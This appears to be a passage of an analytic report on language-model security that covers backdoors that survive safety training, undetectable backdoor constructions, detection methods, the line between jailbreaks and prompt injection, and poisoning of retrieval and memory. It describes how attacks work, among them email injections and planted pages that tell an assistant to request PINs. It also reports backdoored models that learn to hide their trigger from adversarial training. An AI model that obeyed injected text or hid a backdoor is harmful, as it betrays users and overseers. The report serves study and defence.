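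The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training stopped misbehaviour on the prompts the researchers had found, so the models looked safer in tests. But some still had the backdoor and, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, had learned to recognise the real trigger more accurately.

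Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment does not show how often backdoors occur. Later work suggests that many backdoors are less durable than the ones they planted. Huang and colleagues started with models containing a backdoor that the defender was assumed not to know about, then fine-tuned in a second one that the defender did know about. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. They then trained the models to behave normally when the known trigger appeared, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

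These results come from one fairly small model, and the attackers had not tried to make their backdoors resistant to removal. When a model contained two to four backdoors, the first round of fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. Even after successful removal, the researchers found traces of the trigger in the model's intermediate layers. The procedure could be a sensible precaution for a bank that runs its own copy of an open model, but the bank could not confirm that it had removed a backdoor nobody had found.

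### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a determined buyer could always find a backdoor. They imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. The company could secretly sell advice on changing the last digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. The dishonest company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a bank that can only submit applications has no practical way to find even one that the altered classifier and the original would decide differently. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only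 that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also needs. A bank that could read the model's code might notice the signature check, which the researchers did not try to hide.

A stronger result covers buyers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that decides according to the sign of

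Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application written as a list of numbers. The gᵢ and bᵢ are chosen at random and then stay fixed, and training, which uses clean data, changes only the wᵢ. The dishonest company picks a secret list of numbers k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the whole sum changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval. To tell these gᵢ from honestly random ones, the bank would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

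The proof does not cover today's language models, whose developers adjust all the weights in many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists newer proofs for some deeper networks, including pre-trained image models. In all of them the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites an argument by Kaneko that attackers who can only poison data are more limited, because their trigger must be something that training can learn, and an analyst with the weights can in principle reconstruct anything learned that way. If Kaneko is right, how the attacker inserts a backdoor affects whether it can be detected at all.

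A contract that requires an untrusted supplier to prove that a model has no backdoor may therefore require something nobody can provide. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process instead, with the buyer supplying the random numbers or checking how the supplier generated them. This would take a lot of resources, and it works only if the buyer already knows exactly which training algorithm to ask for.

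### Detection work in 2025 and 2026

Most real attackers will not use such careful cryptography, and researchers have made progress against ordinary backdoors. A scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and samples 510 continuations. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and adds each one before ordinary prompts. A string is likely to be a trigger if it makes the output less random and very different from usual, and if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

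Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner also depends on the poisoned data appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked whether this happens for a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, in any wording. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.

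Khilar's method scans the weights without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes from fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. It worked very well on small models, but an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it completely during training without weakening the backdoor. Even when the method found the trigger, it did not locate the whole mechanism. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

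Hughes and colleagues gave the defender less help, providing the weights and the harmful behaviour to look for but no clean model. They tried about 24,000 tokens as possible triggers and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger was always among the tokens tested, an advantage an actual auditor would not have. Three methods that had to construct a trigger from scratch never found it. Qin, Hua and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 with triggers defined by meaning. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew what the backdoor did.

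A customer who can only send queries has fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested "self-feeding", which repeatedly uses a model's answer as its next prompt until the conversation drifts into the hidden behaviour. A model's operator can also use a probe, a small classifier that monitors the model's internal state and detects when the backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes worked well on deliberately backdoored models, even when the probes were built from examples that did not contain the trigger.

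| Method | Access it needs | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | Detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Weight reading by Khilar | Weights, base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases |
| Token ranking by Hughes and colleagues | Weights, the suspected behaviour and a list containing the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases |
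| Self-feeding | Queries only | Detected 5 of 6 models; 92% of alarms were correct |
| Probes, as reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Internal activations while the model runs | Over 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing |

The percentages are not comparable, because each team built its own backdoors and made different assumptions. A bank that rents its model could run only the self-feeding test on its own. It would need the provider's cooperation for the others. If the bank's questionnaire asked only whether the provider "scans for backdoors", the bank would not learn which kind the scan can find.

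### Evasion and ordinary jailbreaks

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. A bank that finds a strangely worded loan application that its model always approves may not be able to tell from the application alone whether the cause is evasion or a backdoor. Replacing the model with a trustworthy copy would remove a backdoor, but evasion would still work because it exploits a weakness that arises even when nobody has tampered with the training.

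Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that their backdoors require a secret key, whereas anyone might discover and exploit a natural weakness. The backdoors can work with much smaller changes to the input. Natural adversarial examples for an input of d numbers typically need a change of roughly √d, while the backdoor needs about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is about 2.5 instead of 100. A buyer who does not trust whoever trained a model therefore gets little assurance from a certificate that the training method produces robust models.

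A jailbreak phrase that a user finds by trial and error also works on an unmodified model, but it is easy to mistake for a planted trigger, especially during a search for one. On one of the backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues tested, a typical random token got past refusals 53% of the time. *ToxScreen* offers a partial remedy, which is to measure how far a phrase bypasses the weights behind the model's refusals. This measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. An undated abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that people who hunt for backdoors are likely to find jailbreaks instead.

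The most direct way to check for a backdoor is to try the suspect phrase on a clean copy of the same model. If it works there too, it is not evidence of tampering. Judging by whether the phrase looks planted is less reliable, because wording the attacker never chose can also trigger a backdoor. After Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to references to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor in up to 97% of tests. A user who stumbled on such a phrase could mistakenly report it as an ordinary jailbreak.

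### A planted trigger that switches off refusals

Some attackers plant a backdoor so that people can jailbreak the model later. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoned model in which a word or phrase acts as "a universal jailbreak". *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) credits the attack to Rando and Tramèr, whose trigger made a model comply with any harmful request that contained it. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor of this type in Llama 3.1 8B raised compliance with harmful requests from 23% to 82%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger made such models' internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one.

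"Backdoor" and "jailbreak" are both correct here, since the first describes the model and the second describes what a user does with it. But NIST defines a jailbreak by its intention to get round restrictions, so a customer who types the trigger by accident activates the backdoor without jailbreaking the model. The person who planted the trigger may not jailbreak the assistant either, because they may never use it.

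An output filter could block a harmful answer whatever the bank calls the attack, but the name affects which repairs follow. If the bank records only a jailbreak, it may block the exact phrase and close the case, while similar phrases still work and other companies continue to use the same model. If it records only data poisoning, the provider may spend weeks searching its training data while the trigger still works. If the entry read "backdoor, planted through poisoned feedback data, used to jailbreak the assistant", the provider would know to check its data and weights, and the bank would know to check its output filter.

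## Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both work on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker only has to get text into the model's input, and the two attacks can use similar wording. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who is attacking, who gets hurt and whose restriction the attack breaks.

A customer who coaxes a bank's assistant into explaining how to launder money has jailbroken it. The customer is the attacker and gets what they wanted, even though the model's developer trained it to refuse such requests. Any harm falls on the public and on the bank's reputation.

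Now suppose the bank also lets the assistant handle its customer service inbox. In an indirect prompt injection, a fraudster emails the assistant an instruction to forward a certain customer's records to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The attacker is a stranger who may have no account, and the victim is a customer who did nothing. The attack breaks the bank's rule about who may see records, but nobody asked for forbidden content, and forwarding records is a normal task when the right person requests it. EchoLeak, a real attack of this type, extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 without the victim clicking on anything.

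*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, someone else makes the system act against its user's intent, typically to leak the user's data, change their files or send messages in their name.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, write the model's context as

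C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is everything else the model reads, such as emails, web pages and tool results. An injection is direct if the attacker's text is in u and indirect if it is in d. The survey also ranks these sources by authority, based on several AI companies' documents. The developer's hard rules and safety training come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the business's instructions and the user. Retrieved documents and emails have no authority at all. A jailbreak attacks the top level, while an injection lets text from a lower level override an instruction from a higher one anywhere below the top. The ranking is not a standard, and companies disagree about some of the details.

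### How Willison and Schulhoff separated the terms

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had publicised examples of the attack. By March 2024 so many people were using the term to mean jailbreaking that Willison wrote a blog post on the difference, collected in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He reserved "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join trusted text to untrusted text, and used "jailbreaking" for attacks that get past the safety filters built into the model itself.

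Willison argued that the distinction mattered because the two attacks carried very different risks. A jailbreak usually produced an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the damage from an injection depended on what the application could do. A translation app might start talking like a pirate, but an assistant with access to email might send confidential files to a stranger.

The low estimate of jailbreaking now looks mistaken. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the White House's report on the incident, said the model refused to review some code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the code, and the testers then did further work by hand (quoted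 in Willison, 2026). She considered this normal behaviour for a tool that helps defenders. The dispute was partly about whether asking the model to fix bugs broke any restriction and, if so, whose.

Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, adopted Willison's distinction a month before the March 2024 post. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, described an earlier view that injection meant tricking a model into anything bad and jailbreaking meant tricking a chatbot into breaking a company's terms of service, which made jailbreaking a subset of injection. A discussion on X changed Schulhoff's mind. Goodside had presented an attack that used invisible text, another user questioned whether it counted as prompt injection, and Willison explained the difference.

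A later version, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), explains how the mistake arose. While writing a paper about the competition, Schulhoff found no agreed definitions and followed what seemed to be the consensus. The corrected account defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as getting round safety mechanisms. It also claims that jailbreaks involve no developer instructions, which goes too far. One of its examples is a jailbreak of ChatGPT, and Willison had already pointed out that ChatGPT's restrictions on image generation were partly written into a system prompt.

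AI developers have also used the term inconsistently. Willison (2024) quoted an October 2024 Anthropic model card that described prompt injection as an attack by "a malicious user". This description excludes the fraudster's email, even though the same document recommended precautions that would help against it, such as limiting access to sensitive data. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 instead described prompt injection as instructions hidden in the agent's surroundings, such as in pop-ups.

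In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison wrote that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often ignore prompt injection, because they don't think it is their problem if a model embarrasses its maker. This is one experienced observer's impression, and Willison offered no survey to support it.

### Why a model has no firm boundary

Developers try to show a model which text has authority by putting special markers around the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results. The software encodes these markers as tokens reserved for that purpose. Poorly written software may also convert a marker typed by an attacker into the reserved token, which makes the attacker's text look as if it came from someone else. Programmers can fix this by encoding typed markers as ordinary text.

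The harder remaining problem is that even a genuine marker is only one of many tokens that influence the model's prediction of what comes next. Training makes a model more likely to follow text after one marker than after another, but no separate mechanism enforces the difference. Willison described experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models also use a text's style to identify its source. Text written in the style of a model's private reasoning could override the model's safety training. When the researchers removed that style from their attacks but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

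A model can follow stray instructions even when nobody is attacking it. In 2024 a developer built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the manual for one of Willison's programs. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil, because the manual contained a sample prompt telling a model to pretend to be one.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources. Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the model and concluded that developers still should not rely on system instructions as a security boundary. This training can make injections fail more often, but a bank still needs to know what happens when one succeeds.

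### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who signs as David C accepted the resemblance but warned against taking it further. David C gave the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats that text as an instruction, much as the database treats the visitor's text as a command.

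Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people who are looking for a fix. Web developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent, because it processes both the command and the data by predicting the next token. David C concluded that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. Security staff who expect one may buy a product that claims to stop the attack and assume the problem is solved.

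David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but David C argues that with a language model they should assume the trick will sometimes work and restrict what the system can do. The post repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The bank's assistant should therefore be unable to look up customer records while it reads a stranger's email.

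The NCSC argument is about how current models work, so it does not rule out a future model with a real boundary. It is still a good reason not to accept claims that a model by itself is "protected against prompt injection". SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had adopted the fix. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to their products.

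### Defences against jailbreaks

The usual defences against jailbreaking assume that the user is the attacker and wants forbidden text. Refusal training makes the model less likely to write it. An output classifier, a second model that checks each answer, can block a harmful reply however the user obtained it. An account ban helps because the user needs an account to keep trying.

*SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, tested several filters around Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. Across nine jailbreak methods, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average against the model's own refusals alone. The best filter, which reasoned about each request before passing it on, reduced this to 13.5%. A version of the same filter that checked the model's answers reduced it to 14.1%. One defence, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, raised it to 30.3%.

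These averages combine very different results. The best filter stopped all the jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, which had worked 7.8% of the time without it. But an automated attack that uses several messages succeeded 91% of the time without the filter and 92% with it. A bank using a newer model should expect different numbers, but it should still ask which jailbreaks a supplier's average includes.

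Attacks adapted to a specific defence succeed much more often than fixed lists of prompts. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against injection. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Circuit Breakers, a training method aimed at jailbreaks, failed every time in one set of tests. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injection, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who together defeated every defence they faced.

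The researchers used different tests for different defences, so their numbers don't show which defence is best. They also gave the attackers generous computing resources. Even so, their results show that a low score on a fixed test is weak evidence of security against either attack.

### The same filters on both attacks

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran the same detectors on jailbreaks and indirect injections. They included LlamaGuard, Meta's filter for harmful content; a general-purpose Llama model asked to judge whether each input was malicious; PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that Meta built to catch both jailbreaks and injections; and Fomin's own method, a probe on a model's internal state.

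| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |

The judge caught most of the jailbreaks but missed about 93% of the indirect injections, probably because a request for something dangerous is recognisable from its text alone, while recognising a malicious request to forward a file requires knowing who wrote it. With reworded instructions, the judge detected between 11% and 93% of the injections, depending on the wording. With the most sensitive wording, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so a bank could not use it to screen an inbox.

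A product's name was also a poor guide to its performance. A detector that Protect AI sells specifically for prompt injection caught only 8% of the indirect injections and none of the plain harmful requests. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and tested fixed attacks rather than attackers who adapt. The study also found that the usual tests can overstate how well such tools handle data from new sources. On one dataset, Fomin's own probe scored 99.5% when its training data included examples from the same source, but 79.4% when it included none.

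A detector can also look better than it is if many of the attacks in a test are crude. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that filters that look for suspicious phrases caught nearly all injections that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only about 35% to 45% of those worded like a normal task. David C advises against relying on lists of bad phrases because attackers can always reword their attacks. Damianakis and Psounis note that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible sequences of just 50 tokens.

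Some safeguards around a model do help. In about 600 scenarios designed to test Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic reported that the model avoided 71% of injection attacks by itself and 89% with additional safeguards. Willison thought that was still far too low for security software. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, a fraudster who sent 20 emails would succeed at least once with probability

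1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

Real attempts are not independent, and some attacks will never work on a given system. Still, an attacker who can send email for free can fail many times and keep trying.

### Limiting what an injection can do

More promising defences against injection restrict the system around the model. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, lists three risky properties: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside world. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session unless a person supervises it.

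The bank's inbox assistant has all three properties. The bank could remove one by letting the assistant read emails and look up records but having a clerk send the replies. Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked any two properties as safe. He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can take actions may do damage even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

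Other designs let an agent keep more of its abilities by controlling when untrusted text can affect a decision. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a customer asks the assistant to summarise a letter and send the summary to their accountant, the software fixes the accountant's address before the model reads the letter. Hostile text in the letter could distort the summary but could not change where the summary is sent.

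Willison proposed a stricter design with two models in 2023. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label. The privileged model can use the label, for example to have the answer shown to the user, without reading the answer itself. This recovers some of the protection of a parameterised query by putting the boundary between instructions and data outside the model. In CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, the privileged model writes a small program, and the system tracks which values came from untrusted sources.

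Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest guarantees from such designs cover only which actions a system takes and where its data goes. A quarantined model can still write a false summary, and a clerk might believe it.

These designs also need a different kind of evidence than a detection rate. Willison recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into the model's context controls everything it does next. The bank could test its system on that assumption by replacing the model with a script that tries to send records to an outside address. If the permissions block every attempt, the wording of an injection no longer matters for that action.

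Confirmation steps are less certain because they depend on someone paying attention and the software asking at the right moment. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it said the agent would pause on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Willison tried this on GitHub and an online banking site, and the agent carried on both times. Two quick trials aren't enough to judge how reliable the feature is, but a bank should run the same check before counting a confirmation step as a control.

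None of these restrictions would stop the customer who wants to launder money, because the assistant can write the explanation without tools or private records. Refusal training and account bans would do little about the fraudster's email, because the request in it is not forbidden in itself and the fraudster may not have an account to close.

### The case for one category

Many experts nevertheless treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE, which publish widely used lists of attacks, both do this. Willison (2024) criticised an earlier NIST taxonomy for doing the same. The grouping has a sensible basis, since both attacks use crafted text to exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions.

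Techniques also transfer easily between the two attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found injections that used fictional personas, phrasing that discourages refusal and strings of meaningless characters, all of which came from jailbreak research. Willison accepts that automatically generated jailbreak strings can defeat AI systems built to detect injection. Nasr and colleagues treat the two attacks as examples of one long-standing problem in machine learning. Their success against both kinds of defence with the same few search methods supports this view.

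An attacker can also combine the two. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) compares prompt injection to the first step of a computer break-in, which gets the attacker's instructions into the system. A jailbreak can then get past a refusal. The fraudster's email might ask for something the model would normally refuse to do and include text meant to overcome the refusal. Content filters and refusal training might then stop an indirect injection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes the reverse connection, in which hijacking an agent leads to unsafe use of its tools.

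These are good arguments for testing both attacks together and sharing attack examples between teams, but much weaker ones for using a single control. As with a broad definition of poisoning, a single heading is defensible if the controls under it cover both attacks, which here means limits on tools as well as checks on content.

### When the user injects the instructions

Direct prompt injection is the hardest case to classify because the attacker and the user are the same person. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines it as user input that overrides system instructions, but also describes the typical jailbreaker as the user. Someone who reads only the chat log may not be able to tell direct prompt injection from jailbreaking.

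Damianakis and Psounis classify an attack by which rule the user broke. A user who gets a support bot to recommend a competitor has injected instructions but has not jailbroken the model, because only the business objected to the answer. Getting forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there were no application instructions to override. Many attacks are both. In Schulhoff's example, a user makes a book recommendation site write a threat against a politician, which breaks the site's instructions and the model's safety rules.

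Suppose the bank's system prompt forbids the assistant to recommend shares, and a customer writes a prompt that gets it to do so anyway. Damianakis and Psounis would call this only an injection, because the model's safety training does not forbid share tips. It is also a jailbreak if that word covers bypassing any restriction on a model's output. Both labels are defensible, and an output check would help in either case.

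The choice of defence depends more on what the customer gains:

| What happens | Attacker | Main victim | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer obtains instructions for a crime | The customer | The public | Refusals, output checks and bans |
| A customer obtains share tips the bank forbids | The customer | The bank | Output checks |
| A customer obtains another customer's balance | The customer | The other customer | Tools that can open only the user's own account |
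| A stranger's email makes the assistant forward records | The stranger | The customer whose records leak | No access to records while reading the email |
| A customer pastes in a hostile prompt found online | The prompt's author | The customer who pasted it | Limits on where data can go |

In the third case, a ban would punish the right person but come too late to protect the other customer's data. The rule in the NCSC post works better. If every tool runs with the customer's own permissions, a direct injection can retrieve only what that customer could already see in the app. The bank can also remove the customer's words before a decision. For example, the software could turn a request for a better interest rate into a database search for current offers, then replace the request with the results, so persuasive wording can't change the rate.

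The last case looks like a jailbreak in the log because the hostile text arrives in the user's own message. In 2024 researchers demonstrated an attack called Imprompter, which disguised an instruction to collect personal details from a chat and send them to an outside server. The prompt looked like gibberish, so a user who found it on a prompt-sharing website might paste it in without knowing what it did. Damianakis and Psounis therefore give text quoted inside a user's message no authority of its own. If a bank labelled the incident a jailbreak and closed the user's account, it would be punishing the person whose data the attack was designed to steal.

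## Poisoned retrieval, poisoned memory and press labels

Researchers and journalists also use "poisoning" for attacks that don't change a model's training data or weights. The attacker instead plants text that the model will read while running, such as a help page, a news article or one of the assistant's own saved notes. A clean training dataset and a valid signature on the weights don't protect against these attacks.

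### Planted documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a planted document works only if the search software selects it and the model then gives the attacker's answer after reading it. An attacker can make selection more likely by repeating the expected question in the text. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) treated finding texts that meet both conditions as an optimisation problem. With five planted texts for each target question in a database of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

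A large database offers less protection than it seems to, because only the retrieved texts reach the model. If the software retrieves five texts, five well-made planted texts can take every place. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. This makes the attack harder on a subject that hundreds of pages cover accurately. But a bank's help collection may have only one page about each fee, so two planted pages could be enough.

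Real systems also cut documents into chunks before storing them, which can break up a planted text and make it harder to retrieve. *Confundo* (2026) presents an attack designed for such systems and warns that a company testing itself with older attacks may see weak effects and believe it is safer than it is.

One kind of defence checks documents after the software has retrieved them. *GuardRAG* (2026) fetches ten candidates instead of five and tries to remove the planted ones. An attacker who planted only five texts could then fill at most half the pool. The paper tests this defence on six models and reports several measures, because the attack success rate can mislead on its own. That rate counts every answer that contains the attacker's false claim, even if the answer then corrects it, and a system that refused to answer anything would get the best possible score, zero. A buyer should also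 ask how often the system still gives the right answer and how many harmless documents the filter removes.

### False facts and instructions

Suppose a fraudster adds two pages to the collection that the bank's assistant searches. The first lists the fraudster's phone number as the bank's new fraud hotline. The second contains an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to ask customers for their PIN. Both are retrieval poisoning, but only the second is prompt injection, because it plants an instruction rather than a false fact.

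A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved pages would still give customers the false hotline number. Limiting the assistant's tools would not help either, because the harm happens when the customer dials it. The bank would need to control who can add pages, and could have its software take phone numbers only from a list that staff maintain.

*RAGuard* (2026) covers only what it calls "factual poisoning", meaning passages with false claims or corrupted reasoning. It excludes attacks that flood a collection with irrelevant documents so that the useful ones aren't retrieved. But its title describes a defence against "data poisoning", which a buyer could easily take to include training data or planted instructions. The draft European cybersecurity standard for AI also classes attacks on retrieval data as data poisoning, which is defensible if its controls cover retrieved documents too.

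Some planted sentences are hard to classify as either false facts or instructions. An attacker might plant a page stating that customers must confirm their identity at a certain web address before any transfer. If the assistant repeats this when someone asks about transfers, it has passed on a false fact, but if it starts refusing transfers until customers visit the address, the sentence has worked as an instruction. The bank can't tell in advance which will happen, so it needs defences against both.

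### Planted memories

Some assistants save notes about a user and load them in later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on such assistants, describes the process with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the record of that session, including any documents and tool results the assistant read. U is whatever procedure updates the memory. At the start of a session, the retrieval procedure ρ uses the customer's request x_t to select saved notes, c_t, for the context. If a hostile letter is part of τ₁, U may copy some of it into M₁, and ρ may bring it back in any later session, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory.

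A customer might upload a letter with hidden text that tells the bank's assistant to remember a new account number for the customer's landlord. The hidden text is an indirect prompt injection, but the note the assistant saves is a false fact, not an instruction. A month later, the customer asks the assistant to pay the rent. A filter that searches for hostile instructions finds none, because the context now contains a genuine request and a note that looks like the customer's own. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calls this delayed attack "sleeper memory poisoning".

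*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks. It also found that saving and retrieving notes freely, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more opportunities. A bank could record where each note came from and let customers inspect and delete their notes. For payments, it would be safer not to take account numbers from memory at all.

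It is less clear how often such attacks would work in practice. An earlier attack, MINJA, used only ordinary queries to an agent. Its developers reported getting their entries into memory more than 95% of the time and changing the agent's behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that these tests largely used idealised settings. Many assistants save only what seems important, which defeats crude attacks, but *MemPoison* (2026) was designed to get past that selection.

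*MemPoison* also calls planted memories "backdoors". The comparison makes sense, because a note can stay dormant until a related question brings it up. But a bank that took the word literally might replace the model, when deleting the note would have fixed the problem. If the bank then loaded the same memory into the new model, it would see the same behaviour.

### The Pravda network

The biggest public dispute over poisoned sources concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

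The figure that made the network famous comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

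Only 56 answers, about 12%, linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims, and some of those answers debunked the claim. The 33% figure therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had also published. The chatbots could have picked up the same claims from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, October 2025) reported much lower figures. The researchers asked each of four chatbots 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers did both, using a Pravda link to support the false claim.

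The two studies are not directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, while two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts leaned towards the falsehood. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with a warning. A third study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), shows how much the wording can matter. It tested four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Only two links in the study came from the Pravda network.

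### Training data, live search or gaps

A chatbot may repeat one of these claims because the claim was in its training data, because its search tool found a planted page, or because the subject is so obscure that hardly any reliable page exists. Researchers call the last situation a data void.

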